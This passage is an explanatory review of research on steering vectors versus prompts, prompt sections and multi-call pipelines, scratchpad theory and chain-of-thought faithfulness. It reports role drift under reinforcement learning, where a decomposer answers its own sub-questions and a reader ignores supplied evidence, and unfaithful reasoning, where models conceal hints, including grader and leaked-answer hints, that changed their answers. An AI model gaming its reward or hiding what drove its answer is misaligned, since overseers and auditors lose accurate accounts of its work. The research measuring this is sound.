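Steering does much better when the request is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on requests about personality, sentiment and language, at three levels of detail. A broad request might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to express it through self-directed choices, and an exact one to use the word "self-authored". As in AxBench, another model judged concept, relevance and fluency, but on a scale of 0 to 4, and the overall score is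 their harmonic mean.

These are averages for Gemma-2-9B across the three subjects, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The steering figures in the paper's text are slightly lower. The trained vector comes from a method called RePS.

| Method | Broad request | Specific manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference between averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
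| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Both steering methods work as well as a plain prompt for broad requests, but steering with the difference between averages is hardly better than no control when the request is for exact wording. The trend is the same in the other two models.

Making the vector stronger doesn't solve the problem. A higher α makes the concept more prominent up to a point, but beyond that the replies become less fluent and less relevant. Xu and colleagues found that at the exact level, the score for the concept often stayed low even after quality had dropped. The scores are only a rough guide, because they tested small models on single requests and used a language model as judge, but a judge is unlikely to miss whether a reply contains "self-authored".

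A prompt has an advantage over steering when the goal is a specific word, because the prompt contains the word and the model can copy it where it fits. Adding a fixed vector pushes the model in the same direction at every token, whether or not the word fits there.

### Strong on some tokens, weak on others

Heyman and Vandeputte studied this difference by treating a prompt as a form of steering. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction and ran it through the model twice, with and without the instruction. Because the reply was the same each time, any difference in the activations at a given token must come from the instruction:

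Δ = h(with instruction) − h(without instruction)

Ordinary steering assumes that Δ is the same vector at every token. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the size of Δ varied greatly from token to token, so the prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. The researchers saw similar behaviour with other traits and models. The algebra of attention would suggest this, since each position attends to a prefix by a different amount.

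Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that varies in the same way. It multiplies the vector by a factor that depends on the activations at the current token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

Here λ(h) is never negative, and it is zero at tokens where the method leaves the activations unchanged. Training adjusts λ and v until the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. Applied at every layer, the method scored 0.87 and 1.12 on the AxBench tests in the table above. It did slightly better than prompting for the larger model and clearly better for the smaller one, though the smaller model's answers became less relevant. It also did better than prompting at giving three models an assigned personality trait, by about a point out of 100 in two Llama models and 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B, at the same level of coherence.

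So prompting's lead over steering isn't permanent. But the personality experiments trained the vectors only on replies in which the models had successfully followed an instruction. This form of steering therefore refines the effect of a prompt, and it needs a prompt that works at least some of the time.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found that two prompts for the same behaviour can change the model's computation in noticeably different ways. They compared the internal effects of several differently worded instructions to be sycophantic. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, these effects differed from each other more than the effect of steering differed from that of the prompt it imitated.

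A prompt and a vector can also have the same effect on a small part of the computation. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, changing the activations at one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. The change alters the token's key, which affects its share of attention, and its value, so the one token can contribute what the two would have contributed together. The proof covers a single layer with everything else held fixed, and the match gets worse as the prompt gets longer, so it doesn't show that steering can reproduce a whole prompt.

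### When the model's habits get in the way

Zhu and Zhu also compared prompting and steering in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. They often steered only the last token of the prompt and not the reply. In one example, this made the model begin its reply with "Sorry" and then refuse. Brief steering usually kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

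Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the final answer as plain text. The two answer formats are about equally simple, but models tend to box mathematical answers even without being asked, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that this is why prompting for plain text was less effective.

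Steering can also make an existing instruction more effective. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on formatting instructions, such as including two sections. Compliance was between 62% and 86% with prompting alone. Adding a vector at one layer, with a strength that varied by token, raised this to between 83% and 93%, but made the output of most of the models less coherent. The same steering without the instruction did worse than prompting in three of the four models. This comparison somewhat disadvantages steering, because a single vector for "include a certain number of sections" can't specify the number.

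When Tan and colleagues told models to use deduction, induction or abduction, the models mostly used whichever type suited the problem. To look for signs of the instruction inside the six open models, they trained a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations which type of reasoning the prompt had demanded. They used only the activations at the question's own tokens, averaged together.

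The probes identified the requested type of reasoning almost perfectly, even when the model then reasoned differently. Tan and colleagues report that middle and late layers encode the type of reasoning, and conclude that the models represent the instruction but fail to follow it at a later stage. The failure therefore can't be due to the instruction fading before it reached the question.

The probes are weaker evidence that the models understood the instruction. Each type of reasoning had one fixed prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting that prompt's wording. The AxBench results are another reason for caution, because a concept can be detectable in a model's activations without those activations giving any control over it. Probes for predicting whether the model would comply were only moderately accurate, and did best in the middle and late layers of the OLMo and Qwen models. The written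 reasoning depends on more than whether the instruction is present.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models whether their answers were true and measured the probability of "True". For wrong answers, it averaged 0.57 when the model had complied and 0.48 when it hadn't. For correct answers, the averages were 0.71 and 0.69, a very small difference. The researchers interpret the lower probabilities as a sign of internal conflict in models that disobey. They might also arise because some problems make models both less compliant and less certain.

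The steering experiment is better evidence because Tan and colleagues changed the activations and observed the result. They collected pairs of responses to the same question, one that followed the instruction about reasoning and one that didn't. In each pair, the instruction demanded the same type of reasoning for both responses, and the responses were either both right or both wrong. The researchers averaged the difference in activations to get a vector for compliance, with little contamination from correctness or any one type of reasoning. They added this vector in layers 14 to 17 of OLMo3-7B, the least compliant of their models.

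Compliance rose with the strength of the vector, by up to 29%. The effect was especially clear when the prompt called for induction or deduction on the stories, which suit abduction. With the instruction to use abduction, accuracy fell as steering got stronger, apparently because the model did not mark its final answer as required. With the instructions to use induction or deduction, accuracy first fell and then rose to a peak. Steering away from compliance improved accuracy with all three instructions and made the model more likely to answer without reasoning.

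The prompt still had to say "induction" or "deduction". The vector made the model more likely to follow that instruction but didn't itself contain a method of reasoning. The judge classified the reasoning steps the model wrote, so the result shows control of the text but not whether the answer came from those steps.

A prompt is usually better than steering for controlling features of a reply such as its subject, tone and exact wording, and it requires no access to the activations. Steering is most useful when the model represents the request but tends to do something else, as with plain-text answers and unsuitable types of reasoning. The evidence on controlling the method of reasoning so far comes from small models, where using the instruction and the vector together worked best.

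## Experiments on modules defined by prompts

Modules can be sections of one prompt or separate calls to a model. Sections can interfere with each other, while a separate call may lack information that the previous call didn't pass on. If developers train the whole system to give correct answers, its modules may stop doing the jobs their prompts describe.

### Sections of one prompt

Attention runs over the whole prompt, so a heading doesn't isolate a section from the others. Because the exponentials in the attention formula are always positive, even an irrelevant section has some influence, but the formula doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

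Lin and Liu tested this on career-ops, an open-source agent that evaluates job descriptions. One part of its prompt tells the model to score, from 1 to 5, how well a candidate's background matches the job. Lin and Liu left that part alone and made one of three changes elsewhere:

- more text: an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes
- irrelevant content: a "Professional Chef" entry in a table of job types, with a note about evaluating culinary work
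- a new layout: different heading levels, emoji markers and a different order of sections, with the same meaning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored 12 job descriptions, none of them for a chef, three times with each version of the prompt. The average score with the original prompt was 2.72.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe module | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
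| Chef entry | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| New layout | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the chef entry had a detectable effect. It raised the scores of 8 of the 12 jobs but didn't change any of the agent's recommendations. Lin and Liu argue that such small shifts still matter, because they can affect rankings and add up over thousands of decisions, and a developer who checks only the recommendations won't notice them.

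This evidence is weak because it comes from one agent, one model and 12 job descriptions. An ordinary t-test based on the published effect size gives a p-value of about 0.05, before correcting for testing three changes. The other two results don't rule out interference. For example, the interval for the new layout includes a drop of 0.25, which is larger than the effect of the chef entry.

It's also debatable whether the chef entry was in a separate module. The entry was irrelevant to the 12 jobs, but it was part of the table of job types. Lin and Liu chose the match score as their main measure because it depends more directly on that table than the agent's other scores do. The recipe module was a better example of an unrelated section, and it had no detectable effect.

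Sections of a prompt can also directly contradict each other. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents from February 2026. Claude Code's prompt was 1,490 lines long. Its general instructions required the agent to always use a to-do list tool, while its instructions for saving code changes prohibited ever using it. Mason found four such contradictions in the prompt, and 13 cases where it repeated a rule in slightly different words. In another case, a planning mode restricted the file-editing tools while a general rule prohibited using the command line for file operations, so the agent had no permitted way to edit files.

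Mason analysed the prompts' text, not the agents' behaviour, so the contradictions may do little harm. A model could sensibly treat the rule about saving changes as an exception to the general one. But ordinary software often reports an error when two parts conflict, whereas a model just does one thing or the other. However, by Mason's count, a simple program could detect 20 of the 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt without using a language model.

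### A boundary that attention can't cross

Lin and Liu ask whether AI companies could offer prompt segments with restricted attention between them. Block attention already does something close to this, although its purpose is to save computing time. Each block of the input attends only to itself, except the last, which attends to everything. Software can then compute a document's keys and values once and reuse them in other prompts.

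Models need training to work well with block attention. In *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. Qwen3-14B averaged 42.7 with ordinary attention and 34.0 with a training-free version of block attention. After they trained it to imitate the original model's predictions, it averaged 42.5 with block attention.

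A real boundary is therefore possible with little loss of accuracy, but it requires changes to the attention calculation and the weights, which a prompt can't make. The isolation would also be only partial. If the chef entry and the scoring rules were in separate blocks, the entry couldn't alter the vectors for the rules, but the model's reply would still attend to both, so the entry could influence the score directly. Li and colleagues tested tasks such as answering questions about documents, not prompts with several sets of instructions.

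### What separate calls lose

Giving each job its own call keeps irrelevant instructions out of the sequence altogether. It also keeps out everything that the previous call didn't pass on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe this loss with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single call could read, and M the message that one call passes to another. M is computed from C, so

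I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It follows that the best possible predictor with access to C is at least as accurate as the best one with access only to M. Anyone who has C could produce M from it and then do whatever the second predictor does.

The theorem is about ideal predictors. A real model may overlook a fact in a long text but use it correctly when it appears in a short message. The message can also contain results that the next call would otherwise have to compute. So finding out whether splitting a task helps or hurts a particular model requires experiments.

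Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the loss in pipelines, which are fixed sequences of calls. The first stage always receives the original problem. In the isolated version of a pipeline, every later stage receives only the previous stage's message. In the restored version, every later stage also receives the original problem. The stages, their instructions and the limit on output length are otherwise the same, and the decomposition tax is

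tax = accuracy with the problem restored − accuracy with isolated stages

Bu and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two datasets. MATH-500 contains competition-style mathematics problems, and GSM-Hard is a harder version of a set of school word problems. In their main four-stage pipeline, the first stage lists the problem's numerical quantities and its question, a later stage sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

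The largest tax was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems with isolated stages, 55.5% with the problem restored, and 79.5% in a single call. Restoring the problem therefore recovered 63% of the 64.5-point gap between the isolated pipeline and the single call. The median recovery was also 63% across all the cases in which a single call was more than five points ahead.

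Most taxes were much smaller. They averaged 15.2 points when the pipeline's first stage condensed the problem and 3.9 points when it restated the problem more fully. Still, the tax on MATH-500 in the four-stage pipeline was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models.

Restoring the problem also makes the prompts longer, and the added length alone might help. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks, leaving at most one word and keeping the layout. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point in the three models tested. They ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, so it doesn't cover the 40.5-point result.

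Bu and colleagues also restored only part of the problem. Restoring half of it recovered almost none of the tax, and restoring three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This makes sense if most problems can't be solved without some particular detail. However, they didn't let the isolated stages spend an equal number of extra tokens on reasoning, and the tax might be smaller with those tokens.

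### Why the message matters so much

In an example not taken from the paper, Ana has three times as many stamps as Ben, they have 48 together, and the question is how many Ana has. A first stage that lists the quantities and the question might write "3; 48; Ana's stamps". The next stage can't determine from this whether to multiply or divide, and could easily answer 144 or 16. If the first stage instead writes that Ana has three times as many stamps as Ben and that the total is 48, the next stage can work out the correct answer, 36.

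Bu and colleagues varied the instruction for the first stage of a three-stage pipeline. They asked for either the numerical quantities and the question, or those plus "every relationship stated between them", in the form of either a list or prose. The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the first stage must pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
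| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships reduced the list's tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. It also reduced the tax in all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prompting worked well here because a few extra words controlled what the message contained, which largely determined whether the next stage could succeed.

Some of the tax in this experiment came from the mathematical wording of the instructions. When Bu and colleagues removed that wording, the tax of the condensed list on MATH-500 fell by 11.5 to 35 points in the seven models that had one. An instruction to list "numerical quantities" may poorly suit algebra or geometry problems. In a four-stage pipeline, though, most models still had the tax after the same kind of rewording.

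If the problem can be restored to only one stage, it should be the stage after the message that loses information. Bu and colleagues tested seven models on a pipeline in which the second stage condensed the problem for the third. Restoring the problem to the third stage worked better than restoring it to the second for all seven models on both problem sets. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, restoring it to every stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points, and restoring it only to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5. Restoring it only to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, because that stage still wrote a condensed message.

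It's harder to predict which stage will degrade most. Bu and colleagues proposed a rule based on whether a message condenses the problem and whether the next stage may do its own reasoning. They recorded the rule's predictions before testing it on two new pipelines, and the rule failed. They recommend restoring the problem to one stage at a time and measuring the effect.

The isolated pipeline is also more restrictive than many real systems, which pass on the whole history rather than just the latest message. The tax may be smaller outside mathematics. It was lower on a simple task about the last letters of words than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. Bu and colleagues also cite Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), who studied whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful. In that study, a Claude model averaged 85.6% when it answered a series of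 sub-questions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each one in a new context.

Even with the problem restored at every stage, the main pipeline did better than a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

### When splitting a task helps

A pipeline often uses more computation than a single call, which can make the pipeline look better than it is. Tran and Kiela therefore gave pipelines and single calls the same limit on thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require linking several facts. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, single calls averaged 41.8% and a pipeline of sequential steps averaged 37.9%. The difference was about the same with a limit of 10,000.

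Other ways of dividing the work caught up with a single call at the higher limit of 10,000 tokens. A debate between two workers averaged 42.0%, and a group with roles such as solver, fact extractor and sceptic averaged 42.3%, compared with 42.6% for a single call. Every worker in both arrangements receives the whole question, which fits the idea that the sequential pipeline does worse because it loses information, though these arrangements also differ from it in other ways.

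The sequential pipeline did better than a single call when the input was badly corrupted. Tran and Kiela randomly replaced tokens in the input to Qwen3-30B. The single call did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but the pipeline did clearly better at 70%. They suggest that separate steps help filter out misleading text. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the pipeline ahead.

Splitting a task among agents can also help when its parts don't depend on each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams under equal limits on the number of steps, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, single agents averaged 34.9% and teams with a coordinator 63.1%, because team members could research different aspects of a company at the same time.

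On planning tasks in Minecraft, single agents averaged 56.8%, teams with a coordinator 28.2%, and teams whose members worked independently 17.0%. In one task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages left the team fewer tokens for reasoning.

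Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where single agents scored above 45%. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance.

Information can also be lost for reasons unrelated to any prompt. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults by sending workers to investigate. The surrounding software may cut a tool's output to fit a length limit before the model reads it, or stop a worker before it finishes. A finding is also lost if a worker identifies the cause but doesn't pass it to the module that writes the verdict.

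Anthropic's current advice is broadly consistent with these results. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle to cooperate as long-lived equals. *Building agents* (2026) covers when developers should use fewer subagents and move the subagents' work into the main agent's loop.

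Giving a module more text makes it more likely to have what it needs, but also gives it more chances to do another module's job. In the pipelines that Bu and colleagues studied, a stage that receives the original problem can use it to interpret the previous stage's message, or ignore the message and solve the whole problem itself. Either would raise accuracy, so we can't tell from the tax which happened.

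### Modules that are trained together

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, looked for modules that do jobs other than their own. They trained two small systems with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. In both systems, accuracy rose while one module followed its role less and less, a failure they call role drift.

One system paired a decomposer, Qwen2.5-7B, with a much weaker solver that had half a billion parameters. The decomposer received a question with supporting passages and had to split the question into simpler sub-questions, which the solver then answered in order. The decomposer's prompt told it to write "#1" in place of the answer to the first sub-question, and so on. These placeholders force the solver to find each answer.

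One question asked which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer should have asked where Imperial is and then which county borders #1. Instead, it answered the first part itself by finding Pecos County in the passages, and wrote "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?"

Reinforcement learning raised the share of sub-questions containing an answer of this kind from 14% to 60%, with most of the rise coming suddenly after the fourth of ten training rounds. The system's accuracy rose from 24% to 55%. The shortcut works because the solver often fails on abstract sub-questions but can easily copy an answer it is given.

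The other system answered yes-or-no questions by searching Wikipedia. A model wrote a search query, a conventional search program retrieved a passage, and a reader model, Qwen2.5-3B, was instructed to answer from that passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues changed some of the passages. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, but a changed passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows its instructions should answer no.

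At the start of reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer that the changed evidence supported in 86% of cases. By the end, it did so in 54% according to the paper's text, or 59% according to its results table. A reader that ignored the passages would score about 51%. The system's accuracy on ordinary questions rose during the same training. The search program sometimes retrieves unhelpful passages, so answering from memory often earned more reward.

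Cao and colleagues argue that role drift matters even when accuracy improves. A reader that relies on memory will give outdated answers after someone updates the documents. A decomposer that answers its own sub-questions makes the solver pointless, and anyone auditing the sub-questions will be misled about which module answered them.

The role prompts had only a modest effect even before training. The base version of the reader followed changed evidence in 66% of cases with its role prompt and 58% with a neutral prompt that only asked for an answer. The decomposer put answers in 13% of its sub-questions with its role prompt and 21% with a neutral one. The reader reached 86% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples, so the examples apparently did more than the instruction to keep it in its role.

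### Penalising a change in the prompt's effect

To reduce role drift, Cao and colleagues added a penalty called Role Anchor, which is meant to keep the role prompt's effect the same throughout training. For each likely next token v, they compare the model's predictions with the role prompt and with a neutral prompt:

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

They then subtract the average of u over the five most likely tokens, which leaves the prompt's effect on each token relative to the others. Writing ū for the result, the penalty at each position is

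average over v of (ū now(v) − ū before training(v))²

Training then maximises the reward minus λ times the average penalty, where λ sets the strength.

As an example with made-up numbers and only two tokens, suppose that before training, the neutral prompt gives "#1" and "Pecos" a probability of 40% each, while the role prompt gives them 64% and 16%. The values of u are 0.47 and −0.92, and subtracting their average gives ū values of 0.69 and −0.69. If after training both prompts give 20% to "#1" and 60% to "Pecos", the role prompt no longer has any effect. Both values of ū are then zero, and the penalty is 0.69², or about 0.48.

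The penalty doesn't prevent every kind of drift. Suppose training changes the probabilities of "#1" and "Pecos" to 5% and 80% with the neutral prompt, and to 17% and 68% with the role prompt. The ratio of "#1" to "Pecos" is still four times as high with the role prompt as with the neutral prompt, as it was before training, so the penalty is zero. Yet the decomposer would now usually write "Pecos". Role Anchor preserves a prompt's influence on the model's predictions, but not necessarily the behaviour the prompt asks for.

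In the experiments, though, behaviour stayed close to its starting point. The table compares the systems' results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system: accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader follows changed evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

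Keeping the reader in its role lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. When the researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one, the reader trained with Role Anchor gave the correct answer in only 3% of cases, against 19% for the other reader. The lower figure is better here, because the prompt required the reader to say when the passages don't support an answer.

The decomposer system lost 25 points and ended up only about 6 points better than before training. Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the original gain depended on breaking the role, give or take 19 points across runs. (The average accuracies imply 82%.) Their calculation assumes that Role Anchor blocked only the shortcut. Under the penalty, the decomposer's successive training updates had almost no common direction. Cao and colleagues suggest that there may have been little else to learn with such a weak solver, but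 a penalty that obstructed all learning could produce the same pattern.

They also tried penalties of different strengths. A weak penalty seemed to improve the reader system's accuracy from 34% to 41%, while making the reader follow the evidence more often. But the system trained on reward alone scored 45% in the main results, so the improvement may come from variation between runs.

Withholding the passages would be a simpler way to stop the decomposer from copying answers out of them. The decomposer might then write worse sub-questions, and it could still answer some from memory. Role Anchor lets a module keep the information it needs, but developers can use it only on models whose weights they can train.

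### From small models to larger ones

Some of these findings should apply to models of any size. If a message leaves out a relationship, even a larger model can only guess it. However, larger models may write better messages, which would reduce the loss of information.

The newest models that Bu and colleagues tested still lost accuracy, though less than older ones. At the same output limit, three newer models lost an average of 23.2 points on MATH-500, while three older ones lost 33.8. Although gemma-4-12B, one of the newer models, solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call, it solved only 45.0% with isolated stages, and restoring the problem added 37.0 points. Tran and Kiela found that stronger versions of Gemini did better both in a single call and in a sequential pipeline, but the pipeline never consistently outperformed the single call.

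The exact numbers are less likely to carry over. A 40-point loss by a 12-billion-parameter model in one pipeline doesn't predict the loss in a commercial agent, which may have a longer history to draw on and the ability to look things up again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so dividing work among many calls can succeed on very hard problems. Those agents shared a database, which gave them more to work from than one message from a previous stage, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof no matter which agent wrote it.

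That success doesn't show whether each agent kept to its assigned role, because the final results can be correct even if the agents didn't. Role drift comes from a reward that depends only on the final answer, so larger models could develop it too. Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak solver, which made giving away answers especially effective at raising the decomposer's reward. With a stronger solver, the decomposer would gain less by doing this. But a larger reader might drift more, because it remembers more facts and can more often answer correctly without the passage.

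## Evidence on scratchpads and written reasoning

A scratchpad lets a model write down an intermediate result and use it later in the same call, just as one call in a pipeline writes down a result for the next. This helps because a model has a fixed number of layers. A 40-layer model puts every token through 40 layers, whether the next token is the end of a familiar name or the first digit of a long sum. Once a result is in the text, the model can start from it and go through all 40 layers again.

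### Adding with a scratchpad

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) contains prompts with worked additions, including 128 + 367. Each row of the table is one line of the scratchpad for that addition.

| Still to add | Digits found so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 128 + 367 | none | 0 |
| 12 + 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 95 | 0 |
| nothing | 495 | 0 |

To get from the first line to the second, the model adds 8 and 7, writes the 5 and carries the 1. For the third line, it adds 2, 6 and the carry. Each line requires at most adding two digits and a carry, then copying the rest from the line above. Longer numbers need more lines, but the arithmetic in each line stays the same.

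Without a scratchpad, a model adding two numbers has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, and that digit can depend on digits near the right end. For example, 9,980 + 29 is 10,009, but 9,980 + 19 is 9,999. Changing the 2 to a 1 removes a carry from the tens place, which changes the first digit of the answer from 1 to 9. The model has to work out any such carries in the pass that produces the first digit.

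Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced scratchpads of this kind. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size learned the task, and they could also add some numbers with nine or ten digits. Without one, even the largest model failed to learn it. Nye and colleagues suggest that writing also stops small errors from building up, because activations can be slightly off but a written "1" is exactly 1. (A wrong carry is just as exact, and it spoils the digits that depend on it.)

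Much of the benefit of scratchpads came from training. When Nye and colleagues prompted a 137-billion-parameter model with four worked examples, without fine-tuning it, a scratchpad raised its accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. A much smaller model reached 50.7% after fine-tuning with a scratchpad and 31.8% after fine-tuning without one. A scratchpad can lower accuracy if a model has had too little training with it. After training on only 374 Python problems, a model predicted programs' outputs correctly in 5% of cases when it traced each line and in 10% when it answered directly. With more training data, tracing became the more accurate method.

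In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which got large models to write useful reasoning steps without further training by including examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Developers later trained OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) to write such steps by default. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes R1's training as large-scale reinforcement learning combined with fine-tuning on examples. DeepSeek also transferred the skill to smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

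### What the number of steps makes possible

Suppose a user describes five cups in a row, lists many rearrangements of them, and asks where each cup ends up. A model with a scratchpad can write down the new order after each rearrangement, using only the previous line and one instruction each time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a problem of this type to show that, without written steps, any transformer with a fixed number of layers fails on some sufficiently long lists, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

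Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. Let t(n) be that number for an input of n tokens, and CoT(t(n)) the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with it. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE contains those it can solve with the given amount of memory. Transformers also can't solve more problems than a Turing machine can in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is plausible because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

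| Written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | everything a finite-state machine can solve, and some more |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. It includes adding two numbers, but probably not the cups problem. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether a logarithmic number of steps adds a little power. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a tighter bound, which keeps transformers with that many steps inside TC⁰. On this theory, ten lines of notes on a thousand-token problem don't fundamentally change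 what a transformer can solve, but a thousand lines do. With about n² steps on an input of n tokens, a transformer can also decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

In the proof, the written tokens record the steps of a Turing machine, whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. To get the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to compute the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

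That earlier visit is hard to find because attention computes averages, not sums. If the head is at cell 3 after 6 steps and again after 12, the transformer computes 3/6 the first time and 3/12 the second. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) point in the same direction as (3, 1). Normalisation, a standard transformer operation that rescales vectors to a fixed length, then makes them identical, so a query for one finds the other.

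These constructions need special conditions: each attention head must spread its attention evenly over the best matches and ignore everything else, no position may attend to itself, and the normalisation must be slightly more flexible than usual. They also need enough numerical precision to count positions, which takes more digits as the text gets longer. The upper limits need only the condition on precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

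Like the universality proofs for prompts, these theorems rely on weights chosen to suit the task. They don't show that training will find such weights or that a prompt can get a particular model to write the right steps. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for a large model. Still, the theory explains why asking for written steps can let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve if asked for an immediate answer, however the request was worded.

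### Planting a hint

Even if a model uses what it writes, the writing may leave out something else that determined the answer. In one test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) made (A) the correct answer to every worked example in a prompt. Models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote reasoning that justified that answer without mentioning the pattern.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

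In March 2026, Young published a similar test of 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, and

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

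The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. The table covers the five text hints. The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position (A).

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
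| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

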